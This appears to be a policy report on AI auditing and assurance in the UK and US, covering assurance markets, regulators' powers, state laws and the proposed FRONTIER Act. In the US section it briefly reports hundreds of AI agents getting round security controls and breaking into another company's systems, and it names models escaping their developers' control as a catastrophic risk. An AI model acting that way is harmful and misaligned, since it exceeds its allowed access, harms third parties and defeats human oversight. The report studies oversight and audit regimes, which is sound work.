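In its 2021 roadmap, CDEI divided the difficulty of trusting AI into two problems. The information problem is that organisations can't reliably tell whether a system deserves trust. The communication problem is that those who can tell still have to give other people evidence they can understand. The first of CDEI's six priorities was to generate demand for assurance, and the others concerned the market, standards, professional skills, regulation and independent researchers. CDEI saw an encouraging precedent in the UK's cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

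The regulators were less impressed by the market. The UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its paper *Auditing algorithms* (2022) found that anyone could set up as an auditor of algorithms outside closely regulated sectors such as health and aviation, and that auditors had no agreed standards. Companies were often reluctant to let auditors in, and academics and charities that collected data from websites without permission risked legal action. Even a bad audit result might change little, because the people affected had no means of redress.

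In a discussion paper, the regulators suggested that they could say when an audit was appropriate, approve auditors, help auditors get access to systems, and take enforcement action when an audit found harm. They also asked when audits should be compulsory, but didn't answer. The paper wasn't binding, but its suggestions would have given regulators a much larger role than later policy did.

The government's 2024 introduction to AI assurance addressed the problem that many organisations didn't know what assurance was or how to begin. A year earlier, ministers had set out five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and left existing regulators to apply them. The introduction explained how assurance could help companies follow these principles, and advised them to check which existing laws applied to them, train their staff, review their internal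 governance and watch for guidance from regulators.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) identified four barriers to the growth of firms that sell assurance: doubtful quality, scarce skills, poor access to information and too little innovation. To raise quality, officials considered recognising individual practitioners, certifying audit methods and accrediting whole firms. They chose to start with individuals because they thought the market was too young for the other two. They warned that certifying a method too early could suggest a consensus on best practice that doesn't exist.

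Demand had been first on CDEI's list, but none of the four actions in the 2025 roadmap requires anyone to buy an audit. The government mostly expects demand to grow once audits improve.

### How the market is supposed to work

Before signing a contract for the CV-sifting system, for example, an employer asks the vendor for evidence that the system is accurate and fair. An insurer asks for the same evidence before covering the vendor against claims, and an investor asks for it before putting money in. The vendor pays an assurance firm to supply the evidence, and rivals without any lose business. Common standards let the employer compare different vendors' audits, and professional recognition helps everyone avoid incompetent auditors. Regulators add some pressure, because a vendor that might be investigated has a reason to find its own faults first.

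Investors, insurers and buyers may already be creating some demand for assurance. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors now require assurance evidence, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. But techUK is a trade association whose members include assurance firms, and it gives no figures. *Assuring growth* (2024), a report by the Social Market Foundation think tank, listed demand and regulation among the main uncertainties, although it was enthusiastic about the industry.

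The UK government estimates that AI assurance added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed about 12,500 people. It says this contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcomes the barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Even the industry's supporters disagree about how much it will grow. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement from the professional body for computing, repeats the £18.8 billion forecast but also quotes a techUK director who expects the market to grow sixfold over the next decade, which would bring it to about a third of the government's figure.

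The number of firms is also unclear. The roadmap's foreword refers to more than 524 companies in the market, while its introduction estimates that there are 161 UK-based assurance firms. The larger number may include foreign companies, but the roadmap doesn't explain the difference. It describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. These figures don't show how many AI systems have been audited, or how many of those had serious faults.

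The table lists the four barriers the roadmap identifies and the government's answer to each. The last column draws on techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a September 2026 meeting that reviewed progress.

| Barrier | What the government found in 2025 | What it promised | Progress by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | No UKAS-accredited body issued certificates of competence in AI assurance; by one estimate, up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm | A consortium to develop a profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics | Consortium at work; code unfinished |
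| Skills | Firms struggled to find people who knew enough about machine learning, law and governance together, and trained auditors in-house | A framework of the skills auditors need | Unfinished |
| Information | Companies held back data and documents because of commercial secrecy, other priorities or ignorance of the risks | A map of what auditors need to see, followed by best-practice guidelines | Map unfinished |
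| Innovation | Auditors and developers had few places to do research together, and incentives to invest were weak | An £11 million fund, due to open in spring 2026 | Fund apparently only just opening; a Centre for AI Measurement launched |

The consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. Its members include BCS, UKAS, the standards body BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Professional certification of auditors is meant to come later.

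UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how companies manage their AI work. The government's roadmap does not cover certification of AI products. A vendor of CV-sifting software could therefore be certified even if no outsider has tested whether the software rejects too many women.

### What regulators can compel

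British regulators can examine AI systems without a company's consent, within the limits of the laws they enforce. According to the DRCF, the competition regulator can demand data and code during an investigation and compel individuals to attend interviews. It examined how Amazon and Google moderated product reviews while investigating whether they had done enough about fake ones. The financial regulator also has broad powers to demand information. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can issue an "assessment notice" that requires an organisation to undergo an audit.

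These powers let a regulator carry out an audit when it decides to, but they don't ensure the regular audits of every hiring tool that New York's law was meant to produce.

The ICO's largest exercise on hiring tools relied on companies' consent rather than its compulsory powers. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes "consensual audit engagements" with companies that make or supply software for finding, screening and selecting candidates. The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and checked compliance with data protection law. Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools* notes that they excluded tools that process biometric data or are based on generative AI.

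The auditors found some good practice and some basic failures. Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*, a law firm's summary, says that some tools had not been properly tested for accuracy and some collected more personal data than they needed. BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024), from another law firm, adds that some tools let recruiters filter people by protected characteristics, and some guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. New York City's rules forbid auditors to make such guesses. If a vendor guesses that "Alex" is a man, it may hold false information about the applicant and get its bias figures wrong.

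The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. It told companies to process personal information fairly, keep it to a minimum, and explain clearly to candidates how a tool would use their information. The ICO (2024) also published questions for employers to ask before buying a tool, which is among the most direct attempts by a British regulator to create demand for evidence.

The companies accepted or partly accepted every recommendation. That is a good result for audits they could have refused, and better than X's response to its auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act. But it doesn't show how much they rejected of the recommendations they partly accepted, or whether they did what they had agreed to do. Companies that volunteer for an audit may also have better systems than those that don't. Data protection law sets no acceptable impact ratio, so a vendor could follow all of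 the ICO's advice and an applicant still might not know whether the system treats women and men alike.

The ICO's audits show that a regulator can examine hiring software without a new AI law. Unlike an auditor working for the vendor, the ICO chose its own questions and published its findings. It could audit language-model tools in the same way, and issue assessment notices to companies that decline. Staffing would limit this work, since thousands of employers use such tools and the ICO audited only a few suppliers.

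### The AI Security Institute

For the most powerful models, the UK relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. It has more than 100 technical specialists, who test what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Its remit is the security risks of advanced AI, so it wouldn't normally examine a CV-sifting system.

*Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article from the foreign-policy think tank CEPA, reports that AISI was the only non-American body allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release. Within a week AISI, a government body, had published a warning based on its own tests that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

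However, AISI has no legal right to see a model. The AI minister told Parliament in October that the government had spent recent weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access" to the strongest models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The talks evidently succeeded, because AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models. But ministers would hardly have needed the talks if access had been secure.

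*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action by a company if AISI judges a model more dangerous than the company does. The committee also says that the UK has not defined which risks are acceptable. AISI can report that a model helps with cyberattacks, but without that definition it has no official criterion for passing or failing the model, so strictly speaking it carries out evaluations rather than audits.

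### What changed in 2026

Parliament grew impatient with the voluntary approach during 2026. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found existing law "patchy and confused" and objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often know less about the risks. For example, the vendor of a sifting system could use its contract to leave the employer responsible for discrimination that the employer could not have detected.

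In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The committee said, among other things, that the UK had no statutory powers to see models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no power to halt a release. It wanted new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

The government's position had shifted somewhat by then. A new prime minister took office in the summer and gave Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at Cabinet meetings. In October Narayan told MPs, "We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies". He announced plans for responding to serious incidents caused by AI agents, and said the government would explore ways to verify claims about how companies develop and run AI. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet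 Office promised that details of its support for verification would follow in the coming months.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and water, comes closest to creating a new power of inspection. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment that would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a comment article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause far more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Much will depend on secondary legislation, on which the government still has to consult. Even on Smith's reading, the state would carry out the inspections, and companies would not have to commission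 regular audits.

An AI bill seems unlikely soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek an international agreement first, using Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Most such models come from the US and China, and Reynolds argued that a British law could cut Britain off from them. He told the BBC that it was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, 2026).

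### Is voluntary demand strong enough?

The best argument for the British approach is that nobody yet knows how to write a good audit requirement. New York City fixed a formula in its rules, and auditors must use it even where it is a poor measure of who gets an interview. The EU wrote its duties before the standards were ready and then had to postpone those duties. A British auditor can design a test to suit the product and replace it when a better one appears. Formal certification can also be slow and expensive. The UK government cites a survey which found that certifying cyber security products took an average of six months to a year and cost so much that many firms did without it.

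The argument from growth is weaker. A large assurance industry would be good for the economy, and if its audits were informative, it would also be good for the people whom AI systems judge. But the industry could reach the same £18.8 billion in the official figures by selling audits that reassure people without informing them.

The main weakness of relying on a market is that employers have less reason to pay for evidence about bias than about accuracy. Equality law gives them some incentive, but a rejected applicant rarely has the evidence to bring a claim. The government concedes that companies often won't give auditors the information they need. Its remedy is guidance, but a vendor with something to hide can ignore it or not hire an auditor at all.

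Few of the employers in the Cornell study had posted an audit even with New York's law in force, which suggests that few would publish one if the choice were left to them. The study can't show how many British companies buy audits privately. Those audits may improve products, but they don't help applicants who never hear of them.

Reynolds's argument also applies to only part of the policy it is meant to defend. A developer in California might withhold a new model from the UK, a country of 70 million people, if the legal demands were heavy enough. Evidence on this should soon appear from the EU, whose AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August 2026, although developers will accept heavier demands to keep a market that large. But the argument does not apply to a bank in Leeds that uses software to reject job applicants, because Parliament could require the bank to have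 its tool audited without affecting anyone's access to Claude or Gemini.

The UK could adopt narrower requirements than a general duty to audit. Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models, which would address the committee's complaint about access without forcing companies to hire private auditors. For everyday systems, the government could require an audit before public bodies buy software for decisions about jobs or benefits. This would create demand for audits and let the government see whether British auditors can do the work before the law required everyone else to hire them.

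## What audits do US states require, and what is before Congress?

No federal law in the US requires companies to have their AI systems audited. Illinois is the only state that requires yearly outside audits of the companies that train the most capable models, under a law its governor signed in July 2026. California, New York and Virginia have passed laws about disclosure or auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any of these state laws. It would require yearly audits of large developers and have government-licensed assessors judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. It would also stop states from making their own rules on the same subjects.

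### From bias to catastrophic risk

The first American proposals for checking AI focused on discrimination. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democrats in Congress first introduced in 2019, would have required large companies to assess automated decision systems, such as those that sift CVs, for bias and other harms. Companies would have done this themselves, consulting outside auditors where they reasonably could. Its sponsors have reintroduced the bill several times, but it has never passed. In March 2024 a Commerce Department report on AI accountability recommended that federal agencies require independent audits of high-risk AI, but the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, did not adopt the recommendation.

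Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI bias in May 2024. It would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to write yearly impact assessments, but it did not require independent audits. Before it took effect, legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices and explanations to the people affected. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027. New York City's Local Law 144 therefore remains the main American example of compulsory bias audits.

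By then legislators were more worried about disasters. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking ability. Later that year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got round security controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lawyer quoted in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026) called the scale of the incident shocking "even by AI safety-research standards". In September, ten House members from both parties cited the incident when they urged House leaders to act (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

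The newer laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition does not cover biased hiring systems, even those that reject many people.

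Auditors of catastrophic risk also need different evidence from bias auditors. A bias auditor can count how many women a system selected, but an auditor of catastrophic risk has to look for evidence in the developer's tests, security and management, because ideally no catastrophe will have occurred.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which is a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

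Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes developers' other main duties under the law. Before releasing a new or modified frontier model, a developer must publish a report on its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of its risk assessments. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

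SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it may lawfully use none. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state will probably catch only flagrant violations. It adds that the law sets no minimum for the framework, so a company could write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. A company can also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of the framework.

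The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators did not know enough to write stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad policies by acting early but leave people exposed by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence about those safeguards, which the government can check and legislators can use when writing later laws.

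That seems a reasonable start, but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The report says that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models. Its authors know the subject well, and some now have a stake in it. One has since joined Anthropic and another Cal OES, while an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

Like California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act doesn't require an outside audit. The version that legislators passed in 2025 required reasonable safety protocols, which Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred to SB 53's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million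 for later ones.

### Audits in Illinois, auditors in California and Virginia

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits every year. It also governs what auditors can see, how long companies must keep the results and what they must publish. Developers must have a framework, updated yearly, that covers catastrophic risks, the measures that reduce them, cyber security and internal governance.

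The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on the wording of the Illinois bill, compares these auditors with accountants and says they verify that a company follows its safety protocols and the law. Such a compliance audit addresses the first criticism of SB 53, that nobody checks whether companies keep their promises, but does less about the second, that the promises may be weak.

California has begun to settle who will carry out AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject in September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), officially recognised private bodies that assess AI developers or systems. In July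 the bill was still titled "California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), so the final version appears more modest.

California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. New York City does not require auditors to register. An earlier version of the California bill, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, also limited when auditors could disclose a client's information. It allowed disclosure under a subpoena, for example, or in answer to a regulator's official inquiry.

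The governor's office called the two laws the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires AI developers to hire an auditor, despite what that headline suggests. The register also doesn't have to be fully running until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

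Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a law, which legislators may consider early in 2027.

| Law | Who has duties under it | Outside check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, especially those with revenue above $500 million | None required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None required | Takes effect in January 2027 |
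| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Yearly third-party audit | Signed in July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Standards for IVOs, not yet written | Signed in September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers AI audits | Registration of auditors | Register due by January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | Possible licensing of IVOs | Proposals expected in early 2027 |

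### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Larger developers would have more duties under the bill. Its financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
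| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI | Publish and follow a framework; commission a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on developing AI | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

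OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly be in the top tier. Because a company must pass both financial tests, one that spent $20 billion of investors' money on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but no outsider would have to examine it. This gap would matter more if companies kept their strongest models for their own use.

### The yearly compliance audit

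A large developer would have to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither would be allowed to have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee couldn't depend on the result.

The auditor must get timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer can impose security rules, such as restricting notes or requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The auditor would have a legal right to this access, whereas evaluators of the leading companies have so far depended largely on voluntary agreements.

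The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions and send the government the full text. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

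Unlike SB 53, the bill would also have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Developers would still choose many of their own tests and thresholds.

### The continuing adequacy assessment

For very large developers, the bill also requires an IVO to judge whether the safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

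This standard is permissive if assessors apply it literally. Suppose an IVO values a model's benefits at $50 billion and expects a disaster involving the model to cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of disaster is below 5%. An assessor who put the chance at 4% would pass the model, though few people would accept those odds, and another who put it at 8% would fail it. Nobody can currently estimate such chances precisely enough to say which assessor is right.

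The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, and the Under Secretary's rules could set a more cautious method. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that even ordinary evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. King, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers the lack of fixed technical standards a strength because the licensed assessors can change their methods as models improve.

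To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests, how it would keep them up to date, its staff's qualifications and how it would follow up on faults. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. The bill offsets this unusually direct penalty for bad auditing by protecting IVOs from lawsuits over disasters, except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

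The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it will respond, and the IVO would have seven more to judge whether the response is adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have to send a further report within seven days. The assessments would cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases.

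### Passing one check and failing the other

Marlow AI, an invented company, has earned $7 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development in three years, so it needs both checks. Under its framework, staff must test each new model for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A model that scores below 60% can go on sale without special safeguards. Marlow's latest model scores 54%, a senior manager signs the form, and the company releases the model.

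The compliance auditor checks that staff tested the right version, recorded the score correctly and got the manager's approval. They did, so Marlow passes.

The IVO asks why the threshold is 60% and whether the test is sound. It finds that Marlow's staff tested the model alone, although customers can connect it to search engines and scientific software. When the IVO's specialists repeat the test with those tools, the model gives beginners far more help than its score suggested. The IVO concludes that Marlow's safeguards are inadequate, even though Marlow kept every promise it made.

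Conversely, a company with a strict framework might skip one of its ten yearly security drills and report a material departure, even though its safeguards still satisfy the IVO. Readers would learn little from a headline saying that a developer "failed its audit" unless it named the check.

### What follows a bad assessment

Marlow would not necessarily have to withdraw its model. The bill penalizes a very large developer for refusing to hire an IVO, withholding access or misleading the government, but not for having inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary's rules could require some corrective action. If they didn't, Marlow could publish the negative report, describe what it intends to do and keep selling the model, though customers, insurers and courts might take the report into account.

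An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

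The IVO therefore warns of danger but can't stop the model. This is sensible, because companies would be tempted to influence a private body that could shut down a competitor's product. But the assessment's effect depends on the Secretary's willingness to act on it.

The duty to have an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. If no organisation qualifies, very large developers will undergo only compliance audits. The EU has already had to postpone duties for similar reasons.

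### The 10^26 threshold

All three tiers apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model, which the bill defines as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 and the later New York and Illinois laws use the same threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that, 10^25 operations.

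Training computation was a convenient stand-in for ability because bigger training runs generally produced better models, but it now works less well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the compute threshold. But the duties mostly apply to frontier models, so a developer could lawfully leave its most capable model out of its framework if it had trained that model with too little compute to reach the threshold. A small company that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties, however dangerous its model.

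The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to fix. It requires the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years and take more efficient algorithms into account, but only allows the Under Secretary to raise it, as Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms. A higher threshold would spare companies whose large models are no longer remarkable, which is a fair reason to allow increases. But more efficient training can leave capable models below the threshold, and lowering it would take another Act of Congress. A test based on what models can do would fit the purpose better, but a company can't always predict its model's abilities, whereas it can count training operations in advance.

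### Should federal law replace state law?

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. The dispute over it has drawn more opposition than the audits themselves.

Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and DLA Piper expected in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

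Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. The consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*. Bullock thought it contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

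The FRONTIER Act is considerably narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate employers and others who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Local Law 144 should survive because it regulates employers. Although the clause refers to "new" obligations, it appears meant to cover laws already in force, since the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. The preemption would also be permanent, whereas the June draft's would have expired.

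The sponsors argue that one national standard would prevent different rules in different states, as Trahan's office said in an announcement carried by Capitol Releases. This argument is somewhat persuasive for audits, because there are few auditors, and they would spend their time repeating work if five states each required a yearly audit with different criteria. State attorneys general could still ask to receive the reports and sue developers that break the federal law.

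Defenders of state laws can point out that the states have acted and Congress hasn't. States can also try different approaches, and *Trust but Verify* argues that California's experience can provide evidence for a federal law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. This gives defenders of state laws a reason to doubt that the federal government would enforce its own rules vigorously.

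Timing is the bill's clearest weakness here, because for at least a year the law could leave the country with fewer compulsory audits than it has now. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Illinois could lose the power to enforce its audits that day, since the text gives no later date for preemption. The first federal compliance audits would not be due until March 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO in January 2028, very large developers would have until January 2029 to hire one.

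Some of the bill's supporters want this changed. In an endorsement also carried by Capitol Releases, one safety advocate asks Congress not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready". The sponsors would give up little by making that amendment, since the final national standard would stay the same.

### Positions on the federal plans

Safety groups broadly prefer the FRONTIER Act to the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, supports it after pressing for changes, according to Capitol Releases. The bill only partly meets the conditions set by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants preemption to be narrow and to depend on a strong federal framework. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group also argues that the government should supply the assurance itself at first, because no private market for it exists yet, and hand the work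 to approved private bodies if a healthy market develops. The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors from the start.

OpenAI has also called for federal rules, in a blueprint published on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. It appeared seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act, so it can't be read as an endorsement of the bill's licensed assessors.

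Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for more than the bill contains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

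David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge is that leading companies ask for rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. It is worth taking seriously because Anthropic would help to shape such rules and already works with outside evaluators. It is less persuasive against the FRONTIER Act, whose most expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Large companies could still gain influence, for instance by persuading the Under Secretary to make their tests the standard for everyone.

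### Where Congress and California stand

The FRONTIER Act has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to two House committees on the day they introduced it. In September its two lead sponsors joined the letter asking House leaders to move faster. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Newsweek reported in December that federal lawmakers were considering how to address AI in the next Congress, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

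On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The bill would put third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

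Newsweek adds that the state would assign the evaluators, whereas developers hire their own under Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to assess severe threats both before using a model internally and before releasing it. These threats include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Cal OES could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

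A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers, with independent verification of the figures. It would also let Cal OES limit the computing power used for frontier research. Verifying the figures would be closer to ordinary accounting than to judging whether a model is safe, and probably easier to do well.

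The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two safety groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, support Bauer-Kahan's bill. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who worries about catastrophic risks, endorses both bills but calls SB 27 "a lot more aggressive" and expects good objections to its main provisions. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reported in October that California's legislators also have more to learn about audits.

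If Congress revived the FRONTIER Act unchanged, the Act would probably block the ASSURE Act's state-assigned evaluators, because outside auditing of catastrophic risk is one of the three areas it reserves for federal law. It less clearly covers the state's power to suspend a model, so California might keep that power but lose the evaluators who would tell it when to suspend a dangerous model.

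## How much do auditors of the leading AI companies get to see?

Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they have access to unreleased models, internal documents and, in some cases, staff. They have this access by agreement with the companies, not under legal rights like those Illinois has enacted and Congress is considering. It has already led to findings that nobody could have reached by testing the public products. But in the most important case so far, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication, so readers have to rely heavily on the assessors' judgement.

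### Five kinds of access

Marlow AI, the invented company in the previous section, released a model that had scored 54% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. How much an auditor can learn about the decision to release it depends on what Marlow will show them.

Most outside assessments of the leading models rely on public products and public information, according to Brundage and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor with an ordinary customer account can find out whether the product refuses dangerous requests, but can't tell whether Marlow's model lacks the dangerous knowledge or only declines to share it.

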